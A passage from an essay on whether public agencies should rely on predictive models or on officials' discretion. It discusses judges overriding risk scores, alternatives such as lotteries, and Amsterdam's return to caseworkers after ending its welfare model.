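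Defenders of human discretion point out that officials sometimes know things that a model cannot. In one study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. Other judges override scores for moral reasons, such as a defendant's youth. But if only one judge in ten improves on the algorithm, that supports letting some people correct a model and is only weak evidence for abandoning it.

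A better reply is that agencies have options besides a model and an official's intuition. They can use lotteries or published categories, which restrict officials as well as software. They can also stop making a kind of decision, or offer everyone the help they used to ration. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. Those alternatives need scrutiny too, as Amsterdam shows, since it went back to caseworkers after it stopped its welfare model. An agency that puts the burden of proof on a model should also examine whatever replaces it for accuracy, appeals and unequal treatment.
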